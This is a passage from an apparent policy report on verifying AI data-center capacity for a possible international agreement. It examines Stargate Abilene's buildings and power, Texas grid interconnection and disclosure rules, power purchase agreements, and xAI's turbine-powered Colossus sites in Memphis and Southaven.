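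Companies also describe the same event in different words. Crusoe (2026) writes in a March announcement that it built and "energized" the first two buildings in under a year. In September 2025 it had called the first phase "live", but Epoch AI did not take this as proof that both buildings were fully in operation. Oracle reported that it had "delivered" six buildings to its customer. Epoch AI assumes this means the chips are installed and ready, because Oracle owns the chips and doesn't run the buildings. A building can have electricity for months before it has working chips, so an agreement would have to define the event after which a building is counted.

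Oracle's investor call on 10 September 2026 is the best evidence for the middle of the build-out. Clay Magouyrk, an Oracle executive, said that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW or 75% of total capacity, had been handed over to the customer. This confirms the handover of Buildings 3 to 6, but only as of that day. In an image from late July, interior work on Buildings 5 and 6 still seemed to be under way. They started up at some point in the next six weeks. On any day in that period, declarations of 412 MW and 618 MW would have been equally hard to refute, though they differ by about 255,000 H100e.

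Oracle gave no date for Buildings 7 and 8, so Epoch AI estimated one by adding seven months to the date of a March 2026 image of Building 8. It chose seven months because Building 3 had looked roughly the same in September 2025 and, it assumed, started the following April. But Epoch AI's own timeline puts the start of Building 3 at 23 May, which would move the estimate for Building 8 to about 18 November. The difference is only two or three weeks, but it shows how one estimate depends on another. In March 2026, Crusoe announced only that it expected to complete the whole phase by the end of the year.

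### Power per building

Epoch AI considered six estimates of the total facility power of one building at Abilene, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW, which is 1.43 times the IT power. Eight buildings at that power total 1,176 MW, close to the 1.2 GW that Crusoe gives for the campus.

Published power estimates for the same building can differ widely because some describe the load and others the supply. Dividing the site's 1.2 GW by eight buildings gives 150 MW each, but 1.2 GW is a round number. IT power of 103 MW at Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 gives 144 MW. The five turbines that feed Building 1 have a combined rating of 170.5 MW, and the five that feed Building 2 have 190 MW, the same as the top of Epoch AI's range. Since the buildings are nearly identical, the difference between these two ratings must come from the turbines. A power plant also needs some spare capacity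 for breakdowns and maintenance. With one turbine out of service, the Building 2 group could still supply 152 MW.

Crusoe also describes the first phase as "two 100 MW buildings". The 100 MW must be roughly the IT power of each building, but a reader could mistake it for facility power, divide by 1.43 and get 70 MW for the computers in each.

The range of 139 to 190 MW per building gives 1,112 to 1,520 MW for the whole campus. The 408 MW gap is about the facility power of three buildings. The IT power is more certain, because Crusoe's figure of 103 MW per building agrees exactly with Oracle's 618 MW for six. But the two companies work under the same contract and may both be quoting its design capacity, so their figures don't count as two independent measurements. A meter on each building's supply would provide an actual measurement.

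### Who could sign for the whole campus

At least five kinds of company have a stake in Abilene:

- Lancium holds the land and the grid connection.
- Crusoe develops and operates the buildings.
- Investors and banks pay for them. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, J.P. Morgan led a $7.1 billion construction loan for the second phase. The borrowers were Crusoe, the asset manager Blue Owl and the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure, which have a $15 billion joint venture for the campus.
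- Oracle leases the buildings and owns the chips.
- OpenAI uses the chips.

None of these companies could confirm everything in a declaration from its own records, because each knows a different part. Lancium could report the power that arrives from the grid, but it has no reason to know how many chips there are. Crusoe can measure the power and cooling of each building. Oracle can count the chips and, as the cloud provider, may be able to see how heavily OpenAI uses them. OpenAI knows what the chips compute.

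The companies had a smaller version of the same problem with the air permit, and they solved it by transferring the permit to an association. Abilene DC 1, LLC had applied for the permit under Crusoe's address. *Transfer of Ownership of Longhorn Data Center* (Meszaros, 2025), a consultant's letter to the regulator, reports that the permit passed to the Abilene Data Center Campus Master Association on 24 June 2025. Global Energy Monitor lists the same association as the sole owner of the existing gas plant. The association's name suggests that it is a common body for the property's owners, but the permit documents do not show who controls it.

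The duties in TCEQ's draft *Federal Operating Permit* resemble those an AI agreement might impose. The association must certify compliance at least once a year, keep monitoring records for five years and obtain authorisation before it builds or alters equipment that causes emissions. It must keep the records at the Denver office of Abilene DC 1. One legal entity can therefore answer to a regulator for the whole campus, although the company that holds the records still does the work.

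The association could reasonably sign for the site plan, the turbines and perhaps the meters. But its permit concerns air pollution and gives it no rights over Oracle's chips or OpenAI's work. It could only repeat what those companies told it about them, so Oracle and OpenAI would have to sign for their own parts. Under a treaty between states, the United States would be responsible for the declaration, as it would under nuclear safeguards, and could require all three to contribute, but inspectors would still have to compare three sets of records.

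Comparing Oracle's chip count, Crusoe's power readings for each building and OpenAI's account of its work could be useful because the three should be consistent. A company that wanted to hide something would need the others to cooperate or fail to notice. But all three companies earn money from the same project, which weakens this protection.

### Microsoft next door

In March 2026 OpenAI reportedly dropped a plan to take about 600 MW more at Abilene. On 27 March Crusoe announced a new campus for Microsoft next to the existing one. The announcement included a statement by Noelle Walsh, Microsoft's president of cloud operations, so both companies have publicly acknowledged the project. It doesn't mention OpenAI, so it doesn't confirm that OpenAI dropped its expansion or that Microsoft took over the land or power OpenAI had wanted.

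The new campus will have two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each (672 MW in total) and a 900 MW behind-the-meter power plant with battery storage. Crusoe had begun clearing the land by the time of the announcement and expects the first building to have power in mid-2027. Crusoe puts the "full Abilene site" at 2.1 GW, the sum of 1.2 GW for the existing campus and 900 MW for the new one. The two campuses' combined IT power is about 1.5 GW.

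A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation describes a "ninth data center" on the south side of the existing site, due for completion in April 2027. The location and date suggest that this is the first of the two Microsoft buildings. Its floor area is 738,382 square feet, compared with 484,960 for Building 3. An inspector who scaled up from Building 3 by floor area would expect 157 MW of IT power, less than half of the 336 MW that Crusoe plans. Power per square foot can therefore differ widely even between neighbouring buildings by the same developer.

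Crusoe's plans for more turbines are harder to assign to one campus. It has applied for permit 182126 to build additional power generation for data center buildings on the site, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR)*. Floodlight counts 41 turbines in the application, and Global Energy Monitor gives their capacity as 1,398 MW, much more than the 900 MW in Crusoe's announcement. Floodlight reports that Crusoe applied the year after the first permits, so the application came before the Microsoft announcement. It is unclear whether the Microsoft plant is part of this application or Crusoe has changed its plans.

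According to Cleanview, Crusoe ordered 29 GE turbines in two batches, with a capacity of nearly 1 GW, but did not say where it would install them. Cleanview suggested that most or all could be for Abilene because their capacity, together with that of the Solar turbines, roughly matched the Stargate campus's 1.2 GW. However, the permits show only five GE turbines in the first plant. Because there is a second campus next door, the turbines Crusoe ordered could serve either customer or go to a site elsewhere.

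### One accounting unit or two?

The announcement describes the Microsoft project both as a new campus and as part of one site. An agreement would have to specify whether to count it separately, and the answer depends on whether the boundary used is electrical, physical or legal.

Counted by meter, the site probably has at least two units. The Microsoft buildings will have a dedicated power plant, and Crusoe's announcement describes no substation for them. If they also connect to the grid through Lancium's equipment, a single utility meter could cover both campuses, although neither power plant would show on it. The existing campus may also be more than one unit, because it has two substations and the first gas plant feeds only Buildings 1 and 2. Whether these buildings form a separate unit depends on the switches and cables between them and the rest of the campus. An inspector would need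 the wiring diagram and would have to check that nobody had added a connection since it was drawn.

Fences don't settle how many units to count either. The Stargate and Microsoft campuses are adjacent, and the building filing describes the ninth data center as an addition to a developed site. The application for more turbines has the same site number and coordinates as the first gas plant, so the air regulator has one entry where Crusoe has announced two campuses. A fence around both would make one large unit. But the drawings for Building 2 show a steel security fence around that building alone, with separate fencing for the earlier phase, so counting every fenced enclosure would give several units on the Stargate campus alone. A physical boundary would need a definition such as the outer limit of the land that Crusoe develops, which depends on the property records.

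The legal boundary depends on which company is used to define it. The two campuses are one unit if grouped by developer, since Crusoe develops both, but two if grouped by user, since OpenAI uses one and Microsoft the other. Epoch AI's rule accepts either a shared chip owner or a shared facility operator, so it would permit both answers. Epoch AI seems to have chosen two, because its projected capacity for Stargate Abilene, 824 MW, is too small to include the Microsoft buildings. If Microsoft had rented its chips from Oracle, the case for one unit would be stronger, although the buildings and cables would be the same.

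The choice between counting one unit or two could decide whether a limit applies. Suppose an agreement required permanent inspectors at every unit above 1 GW of IT power. The Stargate campus, with 824 MW, and the Microsoft campus, with 672 MW, would each fall below the threshold if counted separately, but together they would exceed it by about half. If adjacent campuses counted separately, a developer could avoid inspectors by splitting its projects into several, each with a different tenant or power plant.

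An agreement could avoid much of this by making each building a separate entry and adding up the entries as each rule required. Abilene would have ten entries once the Microsoft buildings were complete, each with its own power meter, chip owner and user. A limit on a company would apply to the total for the buildings it uses, and a limit on a site would apply to the total for all ten. Inspectors would still want to meter any cable between the two campuses, because readings from the two power plants and the grid connection would not show which campus had used the power.

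## Texas grid filings and power purchase records

The electricity industry already keeps some of the records an inspector at Abilene would want. Before a large data center can take power from the grid, its developer has to tell the utility where the site is, how much power it needs and when. Once the site is running, a meter records how much electricity it uses. Texas is a good place to examine these records because it passed a law on large electricity customers in 2025 and began auditing its data center projects in August 2026.

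The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates the grid that serves most of the state. The Public Utility Commission of Texas (PUC) regulates it.

### From request to energization

A developer starts by asking for a connection. Companies used to join the queue just by filling out an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (2026). A transmission study then checks whether the grid has enough wiring to carry the power to the customer, according to KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026). Next, the developer and the utility sign an agreement about the equipment and who pays for it. Finally, ERCOT has to approve energization, when the utility switches the connection on. Earlier stages don't guarantee this approval. Lauterbach, Whitehouse and colleagues,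 of the law firm Gibson Dunn, note that ERCOT can include a project in a stability assessment without authorizing it to energize.

ERCOT used to study each project separately, using a process it had designed for 40 to 50 projects. But 225 new requests arrived in 2025, and each one could make a neighbouring project's study out of date before ERCOT finished it. In June 2026 the PUC approved a new process for loads of 75 MW or more, in which ERCOT studies many projects together. The first group is called Batch Zero.

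Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework That Will Provide A Pathway* (2026) describes how ERCOT sorts projects into three groups. ERCOT models those with the firmest commitments by July as existing load. The second group must prove site control, post financial security and sign a notarized statement before ERCOT allocates them any megawatts. The rest can't energize until a later batch covers them. The original timetable scheduled the allocations for April 2027 and the final transmission plan for the autumn. The governor's audit delayed the early steps, and Pillsbury's *Texas Data Center Interconnections Audit Gate Governor Abbott Directive Update* reports that the PUC approved modified procedures on 20 August.

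### Requested, approved, energized and drawn

Reports about data centers often give a megawatt figure without specifying which stage it refers to. The table follows an invented campus through the process.

| Figure | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 1,000 MW | The developer's application |
| Approved | 600 MW | ERCOT's study and the agreement with the utility |
| Energized | 450 MW | The connections that ERCOT has allowed the utility to switch on |
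| Drawn | 315 MW on average | The meter |

The average draw in this example is 70% of the energized capacity, which is in the middle of the usual range for data centers. An analyst who treated the requested capacity as the average draw would overstate the site's consumption more than threefold.

Under Batch Zero, a project can have two approved figures. ERCOT gives each studied project a firm limit, which the site can always draw, and a maximum equal to the peak demand the developer wants. To go above the firm limit, the developer must either let ERCOT reduce the site's consumption at any time or have generation on site. The hypothetical campus might therefore be approved for 600 MW on firm terms and 1,000 MW on conditional ones, and a company could truthfully report either.

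### A queue five times the size of the grid

In August 2026, ERCOT's large-load queue was about 474 GW, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects*, with data centers accounting for about 90% of it. The Texas grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW. The data centers in the queue total more than 20 times the combined facility power of all 96 sites in Epoch AI's worldwide database.

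Most of the capacity requested in ERCOT's queue will not be built. In early 2026, when the queue was about half its present size, BIC Magazine's *Texas grid sees 233 GW in data center requests* reported that projects totaling 128 GW had not submitted any studies for ERCOT to review. Only about 7.5 GW had connected. Companies often apply at several sites and plan to build at whichever works out best, so one data center can appear in the queue several times. Speculators also apply without the money or land to build. Some serious plans fall through too, such as OpenAI's dropped expansion at Abilene.

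ERCOT's own managers don't believe the forecasts that come out of this queue, including April's preliminary forecast of 368 GW of peak demand in 2032. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that PUC chairman Thomas Gleeson also expects that much of the load will never arrive. Joshua Rhodes, a researcher at the University of Texas, told Argus Media for *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) that he expects about 20% of the headline numbers to materialise, based on the history of queues for power plants. Twenty percent of the current queue would still be about 95 GW, more than the grid's record demand, so even this estimate may be high.

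The queue could give an inspector early warning of a new campus, since a developer normally has to apply long before the building is ready. But a real project would be hard to pick out among hundreds of speculative ones, so the inspector could not use the queue as a list of data centers.

### What Senate Bill 6 requires

The Texas Legislature passed *S.B. No. 6* in 2025, partly to separate real projects from speculative ones. It applies to new or expanded connections where the total load at a single site would exceed 75 MW, though the Public Utility Commission can set a lower threshold. Developers must prove control of the site, make a financial commitment and pay at least $100,000 for the first study.

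75 MW is a high threshold for an AI agreement. At Abilene's ratios, a 74 MW site could power about 25,000 B200 chips, or 65,000 H100e. The Act doesn't define "single site", so a developer with several neighbouring buildings could argue that each is a separate site. But the term "large load customer" includes a successor in interest, so the rules still apply to a project's new owner after a sale.

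A developer requesting a grid connection in Texas must disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one. This should expose some duplicates, but the developer can withhold or anonymize commercially sensitive details. It doesn't have to disclose duplicate requests in other states, such as Ohio or Louisiana.

Customers must also report on-site backup generators to the utility, which passes the information to ERCOT. The Act counts generators as backup only if they cannot export power to the grid and can together serve at least half of the site's demand. Whether Abilene's generators meet the demand threshold depends on how "site" and "demand" are defined. Its gas turbines and an estimated 150 MW of diesel generators total about 510 MW, which is 43% of the full load of the campus's eight buildings but more than half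 of the campus's typical load. If the site were only Buildings 1 and 2, which the turbines feed, the turbines alone would exceed its full load. These comparisons do not settle whether the Act covers Abilene's existing connection.

In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all its other options, it can order large customers with backup generators to switch to them or reduce their load. Most large customers that connect at transmission voltage after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when the grid is short of supply. A separate, voluntary program is meant to pay customers of 75 MW or more to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

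These orders could help an inspector. If a campus has to cut its grid consumption by 200 MW and its cooling plant keeps giving off the same heat, it must have another source of power. An inspector who knew when the order took effect could check the heat from outside with a thermal camera.

Other provisions cover a new large load located beside an existing power plant that takes electricity directly from the plant. The plant's owner must notify ERCOT, which studies the effect on the grid, and the PUC then approves the arrangement, rejects it or sets conditions. The PUC's rule, published by the Texas Secretary of State (2026), applies to existing generators. The Act limits the provisions to plants registered as stand-alone generators as of 1 September 2025, so they would not cover a new plant built for a data center, such as the 900 MW plant planned for Microsoft at Abilene.

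The PUC adopted the main interconnection standards on 18 September 2026. According to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026), the commission dropped a non-refundable fee from its March draft and gave developers longer to reach their energization milestones. Both changes make it easier to keep a doubtful project in the queue. The rules may change again soon, because governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised a moratorium on data centers.

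### What the public can read

Texas collects much more than it publishes.

| Record | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Total size of the queue | Everyone |
| Companies' comments on proposed rules | Everyone |
| PUC decisions on loads that join existing power plants | Everyone, except for confidential details |
| Air permit applications | Everyone |
| Disclosures of duplicate requests | The utility, the PUC and ERCOT |
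| Customer data that ERCOT obtains from utilities to plan the grid | The utility and ERCOT; exempt from public records requests |
| Individual answers to the 2026 audit | State authorities, unless the developer agrees to publication |

The public records can be informative. Crusoe's lawyers argued in comments to the PUC that a 180-day delay would hurt developers who had already invested billions, according to Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers*. They also asked whether the new rules would apply to projects already in the queue with their own generation planned. Utility Dive reports that, in another case about loads beside a wind project, the commissioners objected to a second load staying online while ERCOT curtailed the first. An order like that can show outsiders that two customers share one site.

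The 2026 audit is a better test of how much developers will reveal. In August, Governor Greg Abbott paused new data center connections until ERCOT and the PUC had checked the projects in the queue. The audit's questionnaire had more than 250 questions. The audit covers who owns and controls each project, according to Greenberg Traurig, and whether it will rely on ERCOT or supply its own power, according to *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero* (Lahoti and Suazo, 2026). The answers would settle some of the questions about Abilene that satellite images and permits leave open.

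By early November, developers of 93% of the 465 projects had responded, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, and the share later rose to 95%. ERCOT then asked the developers to let it publish their projects' energy and water use, noise levels and coordinates. As of 3 December, developers of only six projects had shown they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT thought the request for coordinates might be putting developers off, so it decided to ask for the county instead. The state will not name the projects whose developers decline. ERCOT plans to finish the audit by 10 December and present its findings a week later.

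This secrecy is inconsistent. The state's air regulator has put Abilene's site drawings, turbine ratings and coordinates online, while ERCOT cannot publish the location of most data centers in its audit without the developer's consent. Security and competition may justify some of the difference, but much of it exists because the two bodies collect their information under separate laws. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that some state lawmakers want to publish every agreement between a data center and a municipality.

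### Power purchase agreements

A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract to buy the output of a power plant at agreed prices. Technology companies often announce these deals, so they look like a public substitute for confidential utility records. But many of them are purely financial. The power plant sells its electricity to the grid at the market price, and the two parties settle the difference from the price they agreed:

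payment to the generator = (agreed price − market price) × electricity generated

If the agreed price is $50 per megawatt-hour and the plant generates 100,000 megawatt-hours in a month when the market pays $35, the buyer owes the generator $1.5 million. If the market price is $60 instead, the generator owes the buyer $1 million. Neither payment depends on where or whether the buyer uses electricity. The buyer's data centers still take power from their local grids and pay local suppliers for it.

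A power contract can reveal little about where the buyer's data centers are, as Microsoft's agreement with the power company Constellation shows. In September 2024, Constellation announced that it would restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, with a capacity of about 835 MW, and that Microsoft would buy the reactor's energy for 20 years. The stated purpose was to match with carbon-free energy the power that Microsoft's data centers use in PJM, a grid that covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C.

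The announcement confirms the buyer and gives a rough scale. Unlike some contracts, it also narrows the location to one very large grid. But Microsoft could count the energy towards its site in New Albany, Ohio, data centers in Virginia, or several sites at once, and could change the mix without changing the contract. An analyst who added 835 MW to the metered load of those sites would count the same consumption twice.

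A contract can be better evidence of location when the power plant has no connection to the grid. Kern mentions a Chevron plant that will supply Microsoft in this way. Its electricity can only travel over private lines, so the plant and the buildings it supplies form an electrical unit. The wiring is the useful evidence here, and an inspector would have to check it even if both companies published the contract.

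### Reporting rules outside Texas

Federal regulators have concentrated on how large customers connect to the grid. In late 2025 the US Department of Energy proposed that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) take charge of transmission grid connections for loads above 20 MW. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) mentions that FERC followed in June 2026 with an order to grid operators on large loads. The proposal's unit is a connection, as in Texas, but its threshold is much lower. The proposal deals with the terms of connection, not a public register of sites, and FERC has little authority over ERCOT's grid.

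The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) collects statistics on energy use and has begun surveying data centers, starting with pilots. Its established survey of commercial buildings takes a sample and publishes results that don't identify respondents, which is enough to estimate national consumption but not to check one company's declaration. In early 2024, the EIA began a compulsory survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose sites resemble data centers. A Texas industry group and a mining company sued, and the EIA agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers it had received.

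The European Union's reporting system comes closest to what an inspectorate would need. Under the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, operators must report every year on data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, 500 kilowatts would power only about 240 B200 chips. Each report covers one data center and gives its total energy use and the amount used by its computing equipment. It lists renewable energy from power purchase agreements separately, so the contracts can't be mistaken for consumption. The EU publishes totals for each country but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential. It also exempts data centers that serve only defence or civil protection, which an arms-control inspector would be unlikely to accept.

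### What access to utility records would add

Legal access to these records would help an inspector most in finding sites. Epoch AI's analysts had to search counties for newly cleared land, whereas a utility can list every customer above a given load and the address of each connection. An inspector could remove the steelworks, refineries and declared data centers from that list and visit the remaining sites. To find sites below 75 MW, the inspector would need the utilities' ordinary billing records as well as ERCOT's large-load files.

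Access to meter readings would also make power estimates much more accurate. Epoch AI's estimates of a site's IT power are usually within a factor of 1.4, while utilities' billing meters for large customers are normally accurate to within 1%. Hourly readings would help show when each building started running. Outsiders could date the start of Buildings 5 and 6 at Abilene only to within six weeks. At typical load, the two buildings would have added roughly 175 to 235 MW to the meter reading, which would be hard to miss if the turbines' output stayed the same. The change would have been much smaller if Oracle had handed over the buildings with the chips idle.

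Most of the uncertainty about computing capacity would remain. Even with an accurate meter, an inspector would have to assume a peak PUE to estimate IT power, and the files would not normally identify the chips. The customer named on the account might be a landowner such as Lancium rather than the chips' owner or user.

A data center with no grid connection could be missing from the files. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) explains that such sites generally fall outside ERCOT's interconnection process, although the PUC may still require them to register. To find these sites, an inspector would need other documents, such as air permits and gas pipeline delivery records.

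Texas law does not currently provide this kind of access. Senate Bill 6 requires the PUC to bar utilities from sharing disclosures of duplicate requests with anyone except the PUC and ERCOT, and it exempts ERCOT's customer data from public records requests. A treaty would therefore need federal legislation that gave inspectors their own right to the records and protected the companies' confidential data once it left Texas.

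## xAI's Memphis sites: power from turbines and across a state line

An inspector with full access to utility records could still miss a data center that generates its own electricity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has built one of the largest data centers in the world this way. Its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, got part of its power from gas turbines, and its second, Colossus 2, got almost all of it from them for about a year. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026, and recent records often call the business SpaceXAI.

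### Three substations at Colossus 1

xAI built Colossus 1 inside a former Electrolux factory in a Memphis industrial park. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), delivers power from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity producer. Texas keeps most data of this kind confidential, but MLGW (2025) published a breakdown of the site's supply on 5 May:

- An older substation beside the site supplied 8 MW.
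- A new substation, for which xAI had paid, supplied 142 MW.
- A second new substation was under construction. It would provide 150 MW more if TVA approved xAI's request.

The site therefore had 150 MW from the grid, and xAI had asked for 300 MW in total.

Satellite images are consistent with these figures but are not an independent test of them. FAS identified all three substations in an image from October 2025. The second new substation looked about as large as the first, which MLGW had labelled as 150 MW on a 2024 map, so FAS inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. But MLGW had already published that figure five months before the image was taken.

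The images were more useful for timing. Epoch AI found that the second new substation looked complete but unconnected in September 2025, and that cables joined it to the building by 11 February 2026. It dates the extra power to 7 November because MLGW had expected to deliver it in the autumn.

In May 2025 the grid supplied 150 MW to Colossus 1, much less than the site needed. Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 278 MW from February 2025, which requires about 330 to 390 MW at full load, assuming a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. An estimate based on the grid supply and the same PUE range would give 107 to 125 MW of IT power, less than half of Epoch AI's figure. Gas turbines made up the difference, and MLGW stressed that it had no authority over power that xAI generated behind the meter.

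xAI has also agreed to reduce its grid consumption when demand is high. If it runs its turbines harder at those times, the meter reading falls while the computing continues.

### Thirty-five turbines and a permit for fifteen

Outsiders learned the number of turbines from aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) in spring 2025, which show 35.

Accounts differ on whether xAI had a permit for any of these turbines. FAS writes that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. But the NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), prepared with SELC's help, describes all 35 as unpermitted and cites a January 2025 application for 15 turbines. The NAACP is a party to the dispute, but MLGW is not, and its May 2025 update describes xAI's application to the Shelby County Health Department as pending. *xAI gets air permit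 for unauthorized gas turbines* (Wittenberg, 2026) also reports that more than 30 turbines ran for over a year before xAI received a permit. The 15 turbines in FAS's account are probably the ones in the January 2025 application.

The county approved up to 15 turbines on 2 July 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk's xAI Under Fire In Memphis Over Gas Emissions* (2025). SELC appealed on behalf of the NAACP and a local group, and the challenge was still open in March 2026. By then xAI had removed most of the turbines. FAS counted 12 in a satellite image from 19 October 2025, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* still listed 12 in May 2026, with a combined capacity of about 198 MW.

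FAS takes the lower count as evidence that xAI was keeping to its permit. That is reasonable for this site, but turbines on trailers can be moved to another one. On 1 August 2025 xAI began installing turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, including some of the same model as those at Colossus 1. It is unclear whether any came from Colossus 1. An inspector who counted turbines one site at a time could mistake a transfer for a reduction in xAI's total.

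Cleanview believes Colossus 1 now receives the full 300 MW from the grid. The turbines bring its total supply to about 500 MW. Epoch AI's current estimate of 340 MW of IT power implies a full load of about 410 to 480 MW, so more than 100 MW would still bypass the utility's meter at the busiest times.

### Half a megawatt at Colossus 2

xAI bought the Colossus 2 building, a warehouse of about a million square feet, in March 2025. It stands on Tulane Road in Memphis, close to the border with Mississippi. By May, xAI had discussed taking between 260 MW and 1.1 GW from the grid but had not submitted a final request. MLGW studies the effect of any new load of 5 MW or more, a much lower threshold than the 75 MW in Texas.

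xAI stayed well below even that threshold. In a statement on 22 July, MLGW (2025) put the supply to the building at around 0.5 MW, under a general services agreement, and added that it was not powering the supercomputer. Half a megawatt is enough for about 200 of Nvidia's B200 chips and their cooling.

The electricity came from Southaven, across the state line, where an xAI subsidiary, MZX Tech, had bought a former power plant site about a mile from the data center. xAI installed gas turbines there, and private lines carry the power to the data center. The table compares the known grid supply with estimates of IT power from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* and from a later copy of its database.

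| Date | Grid supply | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 0.5 MW | No working cluster yet |
| 19 October 2025 | No large supply | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | No large supply | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | No large supply | 946 MW |
| 30 November 2026 | New TVA connection, capacity unconfirmed | 1,246 MW |

A boundary at the utility meter would have recorded one of the world's largest AI data centers as a warehouse. A boundary at the Tulane Road site's fence would have included the chips but not their power plant. The legal boundary would have worked best in this case, since xAI owns both the data center and MZX Tech. An electrical boundary could also work if an agreement defined it to include everything the private lines connect.

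MLGW has records of a building that uses almost no electricity, and Mississippi's environmental regulator has records of a power plant with no computers, so an inspector would have to know that the two belong together. There may also be another connection to check, because Cleanview notes that old high-voltage lines still run from the Southaven site to a nearby TVA gas plant.

### Counting the Southaven turbines

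In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) agreed with xAI that turbines on trailers needed no air permit if each stayed for less than 12 months, so there was no permit application for the public to read. According to the NAACP's notice, neither xAI nor MDEQ announced the plant. But MDEQ had emailed xAI's consultant to ask for the number and models of the turbines and their arrival dates, and lawyers and journalists later obtained the emails through public records requests.

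The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 14 April, counts at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW from these emails and photographs. Soon afterwards, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* found more turbines in later emails, and Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) gave the highest count.

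| Date | Turbines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2025 | 3 | Consultant's email to MDEQ |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | Aerial photograph |
| 7 April 2026 | At least 27 | Satellite image |
| After the lawsuit began | 46 | Count confirmed by MDEQ |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | Cleanview's count from satellite images |
| July 2026 | 57, plus 2 at another site | Emails obtained by Reuters |
| October 2026 | 69 | Report on the lawsuit |

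Reuters and Cleanview both give a total of 59 turbines, but the emails place two of them outside Southaven, and Reuters could not find out where. An inspector would worry more about those two than about the other 57, because they might mean that part of the project lies beyond the known boundary.

Even an exact count of turbines leaves some doubt about their capacity. In September 2025, xAI's consultant put the combined output of the first 18 turbines at 400.5 MW. Figures it supplied two months later add up to 354 MW for the same machines. A gas turbine produces less power on a hot day than on a cold one, so an agreement would have to specify the conditions for the rating.

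A rough count can still rule out a large exaggeration. On 17 January 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. At the time, the known turbines had a capacity of about 495 MW, and the site had no large grid supply. Its batteries could cover short peaks but could not generate power. Colossus 2 therefore could not have been drawing close to a gigawatt, and Epoch AI estimates that its IT power that month was 239 MW.

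The April figures agree less closely. Epoch AI's estimate of 490 MW of IT power for 6 April implies a full load of at least 590 MW, about 95 MW more than the NAACP's figure for the turbines visible a day later. xAI may not have been running all the chips yet. The NAACP may also have undercounted the turbines, since MDEQ later confirmed 46.

Thermal images from 31 October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running, with a combined capacity of roughly 150 to 180 MW. Colossus 2 would have needed about 290 to 335 MW at full load. If the images captured every running turbine, the site was operating at between about half and two-thirds of full load.

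### The permit and the lawsuit

On 10 March 2026 Mississippi issued an air permit for a permanent 41-turbine plant at Southaven with a capacity of about 1.2 GW. Cleanview lists 17 turbines of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and eight of 50 MW. xAI has since installed the eight largest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines*. SELC appealed the permit, but Mississippi regulators announced in November that they would uphold it (Skidmore 2026, *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*).

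That permit does not cover the temporary turbines, which are the subject of the NAACP's lawsuit. The Justice Department intervened in June on xAI's side and asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also rejected xAI's request for dismissal and found that the turbines are not "mobile sources" exempt from Mississippi's permit rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The ruling removes one of xAI's main defences. At that point, Brown had not yet decided on the preliminary injunction that the NAACP requested in May, which would stop the unpermitted pollution while the case goes on.

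xAI has meanwhile started to shut down the temporary plant. In July it announced that removing all the unpermitted turbines would take a year, according to Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*. Bennett (2026), in *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*, reported the first shutdowns at the end of August. But the permanent turbines are late, and MDEQ has let xAI keep some of the temporary ones for five months beyond the original 12.

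xAI opposed the injunction in the lawsuit, saying that its data centers "cannot currently function" without the turbines. This statement from the operator confirms that the Southaven plant was part of the data center in practice, and an inspector could use it as evidence.

The case also suggests that a limit on such a site would be hard to enforce. The complaint cites a maximum penalty of $124,426 per day of violation, or about $45 million a year, while Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. The Justice Department called the data center "a matter of paramount national security", and a government that takes this view in a dispute about air pollution would probably be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors.

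### What SpaceX told investors

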